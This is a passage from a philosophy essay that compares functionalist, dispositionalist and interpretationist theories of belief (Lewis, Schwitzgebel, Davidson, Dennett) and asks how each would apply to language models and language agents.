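In another of Block's cases, the common-sense view is stricter than psychofunctionalism. Surgeons take out people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to the body by radio. Occasionally an accident destroys the body while the brain is out. If the brain still receives signals from sense organs, the person presumably still believes most of what he believed before, but there is no longer any behaviour for the common-sense platitudes to describe. A psychofunctionalist can count nerve impulses as the outputs, and these may be unchanged.

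Psychofunctionalists could avoid the verdict on Martians by taking the role from a psychology that covered every creature with a mind. Block points out that we would first have to decide which creatures to include, and if we used common sense to decide, we would be relying on the theory that psychofunctionalism was meant to replace. He prefers to start with a rough list and revise it, as other sciences have done, but he does not claim to know whether a universal psychology is possible. Until there is one, a psychofunctionalist has little basis for denying beliefs to a machine merely because it lacks some quirk of human psychology. A commonsense functionalist, on the other hand, may grant beliefs to a system that resembles us only superficially.

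### When nothing fits exactly

Real people never fit a theory perfectly. Suppose the detective says Y was in the attic at 11.17, when Y was there at 11.37. Strictly speaking, his story is true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that Y doesn't exist. Lewis lets the names refer to whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near. He also requires only most of the platitudes to be true. Block objects that this makes it harder to tell similar states apart, because two different states may fit most of the same platitudes.

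There is no precise answer to how closely a state must fit the role of belief to count as one. Eighteenth-century chemists spoke of "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, a substance they wrongly thought burning gave off. Lewis thinks it is indeterminate whether they were talking about oxygen or about nothing. It may be similarly indeterminate whether some states of language models are beliefs, such as those in *Same Answer, Different Future* that showed only in a model's reports. Such a state does part of what a belief does, and a functionalist can describe which part without insisting that the state is or isn't a belief.

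A state may also fail to play its usual role in one individual. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis recalls his earlier argument that a "madman" might be in pain even though his state does not have the usual causes and effects in him, as long as it has them in his kind. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) presents this as a middle course between two simpler theories: that pain is a particular neural state, which would mean Martians couldn't feel it, and that pain is just the playing of a role, which would mean the madman couldn't. A drawback of Lewis's view is that what Mara believes may depend on how other people's brains work, so its defenders have to say which people count. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that the relevant populations must be very large, and that this leaves Lewis's theory with a problem of indeterminacy.

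### When too many things fit

A role can also have more than one occupant. If we cut Mara's toy theory down to its third sentence, x and y could swap places without making any difference, and we could no longer tell from the theory which was the belief. Block finds a real example in physics, where protons and antiprotons play mirror-image roles. We can usually fix this by adding sentences that distinguish the two states, as the other three do in Mara's case.

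But suppose we have added everything we can, and the detective's story is still true both of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of Green, White and Scarlet. In 1972 Lewis thought that "X" would then name nobody. By 1994 he preferred to say that it referred ambiguously to both Plum and Green. The later answer is easier to accept for beliefs. If Mara's brain kept two copies of the shop's closing time, it would be odd to conclude that she had no idea when it shut.

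It matters little to functionalism if two states with the same content both fit a belief's role. The problem arises when the candidates differ in content, which Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, argues will always happen with grammar. Noam Chomsky holds that speakers unconsciously know a grammar, which determines what their expressions mean. A functionalist would say that a speaker knows grammar G in this sense if she stands in some brain relation N to G, and N plays the right role. In a simplified version, the role is that when she perceives a sentence, she normally takes it to mean what it means under G.

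Now take a "bent" grammar, G′. It agrees with G about every expression under 100,000 words, but according to G′ every longer description means the same as "the cat". Balcarras uses a mapping, i, that pairs each grammar with one that agrees with it about all the shorter expressions, and we can let i(G′) be G. He then defines a new relation, N*:

N*(speaker, G′) if and only if N(speaker, i(G′)).

Since i(G′) is G, standing in N* to G′ is the same brain state as standing in N to G, so it has the same effects. The speaker takes every sentence she could ever use to have the meaning G assigns it, and G′ assigns it the same meaning. So N* seems to play the role as well as N does.

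One might object that she would not take a description of 100,001 words to mean "the cat". But some expressions are also too long for her to understand in the way G requires. The role concerns only what speakers normally do, and Balcarras argues that if her failures with G don't count for that reason, neither do her failures with G′. If knowing a grammar requires a unique relation that plays the role, nobody knows any grammar, but if any such relation is enough, we all know countless grammars, most of them wrong about our own language.

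Balcarras was inspired by Hartry Field's argument against a functionalist theory of belief and desire. Belief faces the same kind of challenge because it too is a relation to contents, and we may be able to relabel the contents while leaving the brain as it is. But the grammar example relies on expressions that nobody could use, whereas most of what matters about Mara's belief concerns evenings when she might want milk. If we relabelled it as the belief that the shop shuts at nine, we would have to relabel much else to explain why she hurries.

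A functionalist can reply that the causal structure of the brain narrows down which grammar a speaker knows. Perhaps a speaker knows a grammar only if the workings of her brain match the steps by which the grammar builds expressions. A grammar with an extra rule for very long descriptions has a different structure, so an ordinary speaker's brain wouldn't match it. Balcarras answers with Floyd, an imaginary speaker whose brain does contain the rule that very long descriptions mean "the cat". A grammar on which they mean "the mouse" has the same structure, so Floyd's brain matches both. We could also require Floyd's brain to move from a state that means "this is a very long description" to one that means "it means the cat". But if those states get their meanings from their roles, Balcarras says, we can relabel them as well.

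The other reply appeals to naturalness. A natural property marks a real similarity between things, unlike a patched-together property such as being either a Tuesday or a teapot. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker (2004) describes Lewis's general approach as choosing, among the admissible interpretations of a theory, the one that comes closest to making it true. If only natural relations are admissible, N* looks like a poor candidate, since we had to build it from N and a strange mapping.

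Balcarras points out that we could just as well define N in terms of N*. He also constructs a rival relation that may be more natural than N. This relation holds between a speaker and one particular bent grammar whenever she has a certain chemical property, and chemical properties are presumably more natural than computational ones. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument.

A functionalist can reasonably demand a relation that explains how different speakers come to know different languages, which a relation that can hold to only one grammar could not do. But there is no agreed measure of naturalness, and Balcarras is right that functionalists need one if naturalness is to settle what people mean. He concludes that either functionalism is wrong about this kind of knowledge or the knowledge does not settle what our expressions mean, and he leans towards the second. To determine the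 content of beliefs, Lewis considered both their causal roles and which contents would make the person most reasonable.

### Finding the occupant of a role

Suppose a probe finds a direction in a language model's activations, and the activations extend further along it whenever a text implies that the shop shuts at six. For a functionalist, this doesn't yet show that the model believes the shop shuts at six, just as the police may learn whose fingerprint was in the billiard room and still not know whether that person is X. The model might be in the same state when it believes the shop shuts at six, when it supposes so for a story, and when it predicts that a confused customer will say so. To identify the state as a belief, researchers would have to find out what causes it and what it causes. They would have to test whether evidence about opening hours changes it, whether it combines with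 information about when football practice ends to produce the conclusion that Mara's son can't stop at the shop, and whether the model's advice changes to match when they alter it.

They would also have to learn something about the model's goals, because belief and desire are defined in terms of each other. A model that tells Mara to leave at half past five may believe that the shop shuts at six and have the goal of getting her some milk, or it may believe that the shop shuts at ten and have the goal of getting her out of the house.

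## The view that a belief is a pattern of dispositions

A functionalist looks for the state that causes Mara to leave at half past five. A dispositionalist thinks her belief about the shop's closing time consists of how she tends to act, think and feel about it. Something in her brain no doubt explains these tendencies, but a dispositionalist doesn't count it as the belief.

Gilbert Ryle gave an early version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His example was someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She says so without hesitating, objects when others deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle called dispositions like this "multi-track" because they appear in many ways, whereas salt shows its solubility only by dissolving. He compared people who look for a mind behind such activities to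 a visitor who has seen the colleges and libraries and asks where the university is.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Philosophers usually read Ryle as a behaviourist who would replace all talk of the mind with talk of behaviour. One difficulty with this is that how people act on a belief depends on what they want. Gene, in the earlier example, expects rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. How people act on a belief depends just as much on their other beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, recalls Roderick Chisholm's example of a man who believes that his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes. He will go to the station only if he wants to meet her and isn't too confused about the way there.

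Other critics imagined minds with little or no behaviour. Putnam's "super-spartans" feel pain but hardly show it. Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them.

The trouble over desires may have a technical solution. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser (2020) argues that behaviourists can define belief and desire together in a Ramsey sentence, as functionalists do, if they let its variables stand for the causal bases of behavioural dispositions. This makes behaviourism look much more like functionalism. The solution doesn't help with the weather watchers, who have no relevant behavioural dispositions.

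### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel avoids these problems by giving up the attempt to define mental words in non-mental ones. He wants to say when it is right to credit a person with a belief, and he allows himself to mention her desires, other beliefs and feelings.

His account relies on stereotypes, meaning clusters of properties we associate with something. The stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, though a white or three-legged animal can still be a tiger. The stereotype for a belief consists of dispositions. For Mara's belief, some are behavioural, such as saying "six" when a neighbour asks. Some are phenomenal, which are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at seeing customers at eight. Others are cognitive, such as a readiness to conclude that her son can't stop there after football.

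According to Schwitzgebel, to believe something is just to match the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the right respects. Someone with all the dispositions in the stereotype has the belief, and someone with none of them lacks it. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, not even a feeling of agreement, since people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand. How close the match must be, and in which respects, depends on why we are asking whether someone has the belief.

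People often fail to do what the stereotype predicts for reasons that don't count against their having the belief. In one of Schwitzgebel's later examples, Harold knows that the ice is thin but doesn't warn the other skaters, because he would love to see them fall in. Unless there are limits on such excuses, we could credit anyone with any belief and explain away all the evidence against it. Schwitzgebel offers no rule for setting these limits. Roughly, he accepts an excuse when the rest of the pattern would hold in other circumstances, as Harold's would if he were skating with friends. He points out that ordinary generalisations also have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows at five o'clock on weekdays, but not if there is a holiday, an invasion or a freak snowstorm.

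### The professor who believes and doesn't

The account is most persuasive when a person fits only part of a stereotype. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, her black students never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it, and her bias affects her marking. When she helps choose an office manager, she needs more evidence to think a black applicant clever than she would for a white one. She may know this about herself and wish she were different.

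Philosophers have variously said that people like Juliet switch between two beliefs, believe only what they profess, really believe the opposite, or believe both. Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is somewhere between believing in equality and not believing in it. She would feel no doubt at all in a debate, so she isn't unsure in the way she might be about an election. We can reasonably say that she believes in equality when we want to predict what she will say in a debate, but not when we want to predict how she will treat her students. Schwitzgebel compares her to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her love life. Once we know when that woman lies and when she doesn't, there is nothing more to find out about whether she is "really" honest.

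Representationalists think there is more to find out about Juliet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who credit such people with two conflicting beliefs stored in separate fragments, would ask which processes have access to which belief. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, doubt that one explanation covers all of Schwitzgebel's cases. If you have half forgotten an old friend's name but can still pick it out of a list, they say, you have the belief stored but have trouble retrieving it. They think a man who feels sure of a higher power in church, but finds the arguments against one persuasive in a debate, has two inconsistent beliefs. In their version of Juliet's case, she says all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to pictures of conventional white beauty. On their account, she believes what she says, but her reactions are produced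 by some other state that carries information and that she has no conscious access to. They cite blindsight as evidence that such states exist. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object in their path, and then walk around it.

These explanations suggest useful experiments, such as testing which prompts bring the friend's name back. But a dispositionalist can accept the results and say they explain why the person only partly fits the stereotype. In-between cases don't refute representationalism either. Schwitzgebel notes that a representation could play some of a belief's role without playing all of it, and he thinks talk of boxes and files makes this hard to see. Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no clear answer to what Juliet really believes. The remaining disagreement is about whether we would know everything about her belief if we knew all her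 dispositions. Schwitzgebel says we would, whereas Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that we would still need to know what she had stored.

### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists mistake a cartoon sketch of the mind for the mind itself. His target is the "industrial-strength" version he finds in Fodor and Mandelbaum, on which someone who believes *p* normally has a representation with the content *p*, and this representation is either present or absent, with very little in between. When she acts rationally, certain representations come out of storage and cause the action, while others with similar contents do not. Mandelbaum called Schwitzgebel's earlier account of these commitments, in *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019), a fair description of his position,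 though he would adjust the parts about rational action.

Suppose that Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. The representation that moved her might have meant that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge door, or that there is some cheap beer in the usual place. If such contents can vary in nine ways, such as location, brand and price, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. Schwitzgebel thinks it plausible that Cynthia believes them all. On the industrial-strength view, there must be a fact about exactly which of these beliefs she retrieved, and how many. Schwitzgebel calls the problem of identifying them the Problem of Causal Specification, and he thinks that only a bad theory would make us look for an answer. Similarly, historians don't expect a single sentence to state precisely what caused the First World War.

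A representationalist might say that Cynthia has one rich representation, something like a labelled map of the kitchen. But she can't attend to the whole map at once, so we would have to ask which parts of it she used. A map also implies many things that its owner doesn't believe. If it contains a triangle, it implies that the angles add up to 180 degrees, which someone who has never studied geometry may not believe.

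Representationalists might do better to reply that the question has an exact answer, even if the everyday explanation doesn't need it. Similarly, there is a fact about which molecules are in the bottle, though "beer" is precise enough for Cynthia. If a brain scan showed that she had retrieved a representation of Lucky Lager, it would refine the everyday explanation without making it false. But chemists can detect the molecules, whereas nobody has a comparable way to tell whether Cynthia retrieved "beer" or "Lucky Lager". Representationalists are therefore asking us to accept that there is an exact answer largely on the basis of their theory.

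Storage is also a problem, because even one per cent of the billion contents would be ten million representations about a few bottles of beer. Representationalists generally answer that people store a few contents and can quickly derive the rest. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, objects that people can also quickly derive things they don't yet believe. For example, a number is divisible by three only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so anyone who knows the rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by three, but few people believed it before they did the sum.

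Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid this objection because they count only stored contents as beliefs. But Schwitzgebel doubts that response times could show which contents are stored. Cynthia might answer a question about beer faster than one about Lucky Lager simply because the words are easier to process.

Schwitzgebel bases his doubts about stored sentences partly on deep neural networks, whose workings don't divide neatly into parts that match the beliefs we ascribe. Mandelbaum agrees that such networks fit badly with a language of thought, but he doesn't think they are models of the human mind.

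### What we want the word "belief" for

Schwitzgebel also argues that the pattern of dispositions is what matters to us when we ask what people believe. Juliet's students want to know whether she will listen to them and mark them fairly, and a diagram of her memory would interest them only as evidence of how she will treat them. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* makes the point with aliens who act and react just as believers do. Schwitzgebel would count them as believers whatever their internal architecture.

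This is an argument about how best to use a word, so it depends partly on what we are trying to do. Psychologists who want to explain how people reason may have good grounds for using "belief" differently. In a 2016 post on dispositionalism vs. representationalism, Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the brain structure that people have when they believe, say, that their daughter is at school. By 2022 he thought that such a discovery would weaken his argument but perhaps not destroy it.

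### Do dispositions explain anything?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that dispositionalists summarise what people do without explaining it. They cite an experiment from the 1950s in which people sorted playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were not diamonds and not hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that the second group represented the task with two "nots", which take extra time to process. A dispositionalist could say that one belief about the task is a disposition to sort quickly and the other a disposition to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

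Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar point about Geraldine, another of Schwitzgebel's in-between believers. She usually denies that her son smokes marijuana, though she feels suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Over lunch, she deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. Schwitzgebel includes this as a natural detail of the story, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think they can explain it. On their account, the conversation activates two conflicting beliefs about her son, the conflict is painful, and she relieves the pain by judging her friend harshly.

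Schwitzgebel can grant both explanations and still identify belief with the resulting pattern. But beliefs then explain less than we might have thought. Saying that Mara hurried out because she believed that the shop shut at six is then rather like saying that a man shouted because he is hot-tempered. We learn that the episode was typical of her and that she wasn't, for example, running for a bus, but not what caused her to hurry out.

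Moore and Botterill object instead that most beliefs don't seem to have a stereotype. They think the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge is misleading, because so many people like beer and do the same thing when they want one. Someone who believes that it is half past six in the morning might go back to sleep, leap out of bed to catch a train or, on a battlefield, do something else entirely. Socrates drank from his cup even though he believed that it contained hemlock. Moore and Botterill argue that if what people do always depends on their other attitudes, we can't treat unusual responses as exceptions to a rule. They compare dispositionalism to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport.

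They also doubt that historical beliefs have much of a stereotype. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena may do nothing about it except say so when asked, and then only if she wants to be informative. This objection seems to underrate the cognitive and phenomenal dispositions. She would also conclude that he didn't die in Paris, and feel puzzled by a plaque there marking the place where he died.

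The example of half past six is harder to answer with a list of typical responses. Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, uses a general formula instead. Someone believes *p* if she tends to do what would get her the things she wants if *p* and her other beliefs were true. The formula covers both the sleeper and the traveller, and Socrates too if he wanted to obey the court. But it no longer gives each belief its own characteristic pattern of behaviour. Owens (2014) accepts this, and holds that talk of someone's beliefs and desires describes her dispositions as a whole. Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, reject both dispositionalism and representationalism. They think that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we are using a simplified model of her unconscious dispositions, and that the model is useful even though no stable state need correspond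 to it.

### Which dispositions would a machine need?

Which dispositions we count matters a good deal for artificial systems. *AI Wellbeing* uses "behaviourism" for the view that belief consists only of dispositions to behave. "Narrow" dispositionalists, such as Stalnaker, also count cognitive dispositions (tendencies to enter other mental states). "Wide" dispositionalists, such as Schwitzgebel, count phenomenal dispositions as well.

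The paper applies these views to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a procedure for making plans. In a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, several such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

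A behaviourist needs to know only what the agent does and would do, including what it would write to others. If cognitive dispositions also count, we have to ask whether the agent draws conclusions from what it has recorded and uses them in new plans. This is unusually easy to check in Smallville, because the agents keep their observations and plans as English sentences. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that they have beliefs and desires on any viable narrow view. On Stalnaker's theory, even a much simpler program might have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. But Stalnaker identifies mental states by their role in explaining behaviour, so in practice his view may not differ much from behaviourism.

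On Schwitzgebel's view, the party planner also needs conscious experiences to count clearly as a believer. Without them it could match only part of the stereotype, and would be at best an in-between case like Juliet. *AI Wellbeing* objects that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that counting feelings explains more than counting behaviour and cognition alone. His treatment of the weather watchers casts further doubt on the requirement. He counts them as believers although they never act on their beliefs, because their inability to act excuses them. He would need to say why an inability to feel surprise doesn't excuse a machine in the same way.

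## The view that beliefs are what the best interpretation assigns

A dispositionalist can take Mara's beliefs one at a time, asking whether she has enough of the tendencies typical of each. An interpretationist starts with everything she says and does, and asks which set of beliefs and desires makes the best sense of it. Mara believes that the shop shuts at six if the best set includes that belief. *AI Wellbeing* treats the two views as closely related, since both attribute attitudes based on how an agent is disposed to act. But interpretationists also need a standard for choosing between interpretations, and their main one is that the subject should come out as rational as possible.

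### Working out meanings and beliefs at the same time

Davidson set out the method in 1973 and called it "radical interpretation". Suppose a visitor who knows no English and has no translator wants to learn what Mara means and what she believes. Mara looks across the road at the shop and says "It's shut." She says this partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she believes about the shop. If the visitor knew one of these, he could work out the other, but he knows neither.

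Davidson thought we can often tell that people accept a sentence as true before we know what it means. So the visitor notes that Mara accepts "It's shut" when the lights are off and the door is locked, and rejects it when customers are going in. He might conclude that the sentence means the shop is shut. But his notes would also fit the hypothesis that it means the shop is open and that Mara is mistaken every time she looks. To rule this out, he has to apply the principle of charity, which here is the assumption that she is usually right about things in plain view.

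Davidson would have the visitor look first for words like "not" and "and", which have the same effect whatever the subject. The visitor would then turn to sentences that Mara accepts at some times and rejects at others, such as "It's shut", and later to sentences she accepts whatever is in front of her, such as "Shops used to stay open longer."

A charitable interpreter can still conclude that a speaker is mistaken. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have a small second mast, but in slightly different places. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

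Davidson thought charity was more than a rule of thumb. If we took Mara to be wrong about nearly everything to do with the shop, including where it is and what it sells, we would lose our reason for saying that her beliefs were about the shop. A critic could reply that this shows only what an interpreter needs to get started, and that Mara might have beliefs too muddled for anyone to work out. Davidson would say that an interpreter with enough evidence could discover all of her attitudes, but that is what the critic disputes.

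Davidson later brought desires into the method, using an idea of Frank Ramsey's. Suppose that Mara prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care in itself how a coin lands. We offer her two gambles. One gives her tea if the coin lands heads and coffee if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. She finds them equally attractive. Let p be her degree of belief in heads, and let t and c be the values she puts on tea and coffee. If she values each gamble at its average payoff, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, then

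pt + (1 − p)c = pc + (1 − p)t, and so (2p − 1)(t − c) = 0.

Since t and c differ, p must be ½. We have learned how strongly she believes something without knowing how much she likes tea. We can now use the coin to compare how much she values other things, and then use those values to measure her other beliefs. But the first step worked only because we assumed that she weighs gambles rationally.

### Starting from all the physical facts

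Lewis's thought experiment about Karl was a reply to Davidson. As Chalmers points out, Lewis's interpreter is given all the physical facts, whereas Davidson's has only behaviour as evidence.

Lewis too needs rules for getting from physical facts to beliefs. The beliefs and desires assigned to Karl should make his actions reasonable, and they should be ones we could expect of someone who had lived his life. This is Lewis's version of charity, and it differs from assuming that Karl is mostly right. If all Karl's teachers told him that whales are fish, the best interpretation will assign him that belief. Lewis would work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, setting his language aside, and then choose meanings for his words that make him generally truthful. The order is only a convenience, because the solution has to satisfy all the rules together.

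The wider evidence helps most obviously with situations that have never come up. If Karl has never been in a fire, we may not be able to tell from his past behaviour whether he would go back for the cat, but we might be able to tell from his brain. Davidson could accept this use of neuroscience, since it is an indirect way of learning how Karl would behave. He and Lewis disagree about cases where two interpretations both fit everything Karl would ever do. Davidson's interpreter then has no more evidence to use, but Lewis's can still ask which interpretation fits better with the states inside Karl and what they cause.

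For an artificial system, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including the network's structure, weights, activations and history. But we have no complete theory of how these facts determine a system's attitudes.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's version, which he set out in "True Believers" in 1981, is about prediction. You could predict when an alarm clock will ring by studying its parts and applying physics, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. It is much easier to look at the time it is set for and assume that it works as its designers intended. This is the design stance, and it will let you down if the clock is broken. With people, and with some animals and machines, we can take a further short cut, the intentional stance. To predict what Mara will do this afternoon, a neighbour could reason in four steps:

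1. Treat Mara as a rational agent.
2. Work out what she ought to believe, given where she has been. She walks past the sign every day, so she should know that the shop shuts at six.
3. Work out what she ought to want, given her needs and habits. She takes milk in her tea and has just run out.
4. Predict that she will do what would get her what she wants if her beliefs were true. It is half past five, so she will go to the shop.

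The neighbour has predicted a human body's movements without knowing anything about muscles or nerves. Smith and colleagues describe programmers doing the same with Google's Gemini. The model keeps making mistakes because it "thinks" a project uses one tool for managing software packages when it uses another, so the programmer predicts that mentioning the right tool in the prompt will fix this.

Dennett holds that believing requires only this kind of success. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

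The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people are often irrational. In his example, a boy sells lemonade for twelve cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back eleven cents instead of thirteen. We want to say that he believes something false, but it is hard to say what. If he believes that twelve from twenty-five leaves eleven, we would have to explain why he also accepts that eleven and twelve make twenty-three. Dennett answered that there may be no exact set of beliefs behind the mistake, and that to explain it we have to leave the intentional stance and look at how the boy does sums. This seems right for slips, but it is less convincing for mistakes that people make reliably, because we can predict those by assuming that people reason badly.

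### Patterns that no part contains

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett asks whether beliefs are real if they are whatever makes prediction easy. He considers pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which black blocks alternate with white ones, like a bar code, but some dots are the wrong colour.

Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them one by one. Suppose the data are a striped picture made of 900 dots in two colours. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, you can instead send the rule for the stripes and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the list takes 90 bits, and the rule adds only a little. With 90 wrong dots the list would take 900 bits and save nothing, though a cleverer code could still describe the whole picture in about 420. If half the dots are wrong,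 in no particular order, the stripes are gone and no code helps. By this test the stripes are real whether or not anyone notices them, although they belong to the picture as a whole and not to any single dot. If nine dots are wrong and you cover one dot at random, you can use the stripes to predict its colour correctly 99 times out of 100.

Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. These are the only rules. One arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, although no cell moves and none contains a record of where the glider is going. Someone who spots a glider can predict at once that it will have moved a hundred cells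 along the diagonal after four hundred steps, provided nothing is in its way.

Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way. If we describe Mara as wanting milk and believing that the shop shuts at six, we leave out nearly everything about her body and get a few predictions wrong, but we can say a great deal about what she will do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make the same point about someone buying a coffee: an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is far simpler than one in terms of cells, and almost as accurate.

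Something inside Mara must produce the pattern, and Dennett accepted that it might be a language of thought. But he regarded this as a hypothesis about why the intentional stance works, and Mara would have the same beliefs even if it were false.

### Thermostats and lecterns

We can predict that a thermostat will turn the heating on by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett didn't try to avoid the conclusion that thermostats have beliefs, but he set limits to it. We could also suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could already predict that without supposing it has beliefs. The intentional stance has to be a way of learning something that we couldn't learn as easily by other means.

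A thermostat barely passes this test. "It turns the heating on below 20 degrees" is as short as any description of its beliefs and predicts just as much. Little makes its state a belief about a room, because you could connect the same device to a fish tank. If engineers add sensors for open windows, a record of when people come home, and several ways of warming the house, the wiring takes longer to describe, but it is still easy to say that the device wants the house warm by six and believes that a window is open. It also becomes harder to move the device to a fish tank and have it still work. Dennett thinks there is no point in this progression at which real belief begins.

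Lederman and Mahowald also accept that, on this view, very simple creatures may have attitudes, and they stress that attitudes do not require consciousness or intelligence. Chalmers prefers to say that a thermostat has attitudes in a "generalized" sense. It represents the temperature as 60 degrees, say, and has the goal of 70, without having a mind. Chalmers's wording will suit anyone who thinks a believer must have a mind, but he and Dennett seem to disagree more about how to use the word "belief" than about what thermostats are like.

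### Are beliefs useful fictions?

Dennett has compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole, where there is no metal, yet engineers can use it to work out whether the ring will tip over. Critics took the comparison to mean that beliefs are convenient fictions, which we would give up if we knew enough physics.

"True Believers" replies with a story about Martians who can predict everything we do from the physical stance. A woman on the telephone says that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian makes the same prediction after enormous calculations about particles, and can't understand how the human managed it so quickly. Dennett concludes that the Martians have missed something objective. People can order the same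 shares by telephone, by letter or in countless other ways, and a list of the particles involved would not show what these actions have in common.

This is a good reply to the charge that beliefs are fictions, but it leaves room for doubt about what kind of reality they have. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, calls himself "shy about drawing ultimate conclusions" on the grand topics of metaphysics, though one of his critics, John Haugeland, read him as contributing to metaphysics. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, offers a comparison that may work better than centres of gravity. Perceivable colours don't line up neatly with any physical property of the things that have them, yet few people would conclude that tomatoes aren't really red. Curry argues that the beliefs we attribute to each other in everyday life likewise don't line up with the inner states that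 some cognitive scientists call beliefs. If so, we should keep the two apart, and interpretationism is a theory only of the everyday kind.

Others have objected that a system might be easy to interpret and still lack "intrinsic intentionality", meaning thoughts that are about something in their own right. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) responds by asking what such a system would be unable to do. He was then working with MIT engineers who were building a humanoid robot called Cog. Suppose Cog could find a thorn in its finger, recognise it as bad, and promptly pull it out. The engineers would not be impressed to hear that it still lacked something, unless the lack would make it blunder or fail in some other way. Dennett's question is a fair one in engineering, but the objectors never claimed that Cog would perform badly, so someone who thinks that belief takes more than competence has no reason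 to give up that view.

### What does ChatGPT want?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to language models in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). Their formulation, as quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. We can therefore learn what ChatGPT wants by comparing hypotheses about its desires, without having to find a desire inside it. If it wants users to know the truth, it should correct someone who gets a shop's closing time wrong. If it wants to please them, it may agree. If it wants both, we should be able to say when it will correct them and when it will agree.

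The formulation doesn't specify how well is "sufficiently well", or what we are interpreting. The beliefs might belong to the trained model, to the model as it runs in one conversation, or to a character that it plays. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests that we are talking to something that lasts as long as the memory of a particular conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which require only that its behaviour be interpretable in the right way, so he doesn't have to decide whether they are real beliefs and desires. A hypothesis about what ChatGPT wants might succeed for one of these candidates and fail for another. For example, a model that plays a liar in one conversation and a nurse in the next may be easy to predict within each, even if no single set of desires fits both.

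Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act for the view to apply, and reach only a tentative verdict. Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard to be sure. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so if we know two of them we can usually work out the third. We can infer what a dog believes from what it does because we are fairly sure that it wants food. With a language model we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. The fact that training rewarded a model for predicting text well doesn't show that it wants to do so. Evolution favoured animals that left descendants, but animals don't act with that aim in mind.

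A model's beliefs also shift easily with its prompt, so an experiment designed to reveal them may change them or lead the model to role-play. A person's actions can contradict their words, but a model that only chats takes no other actions to compare with what it says. Smith and colleagues expect models that carry out tasks, such as writing and running software, to be easier to interpret.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

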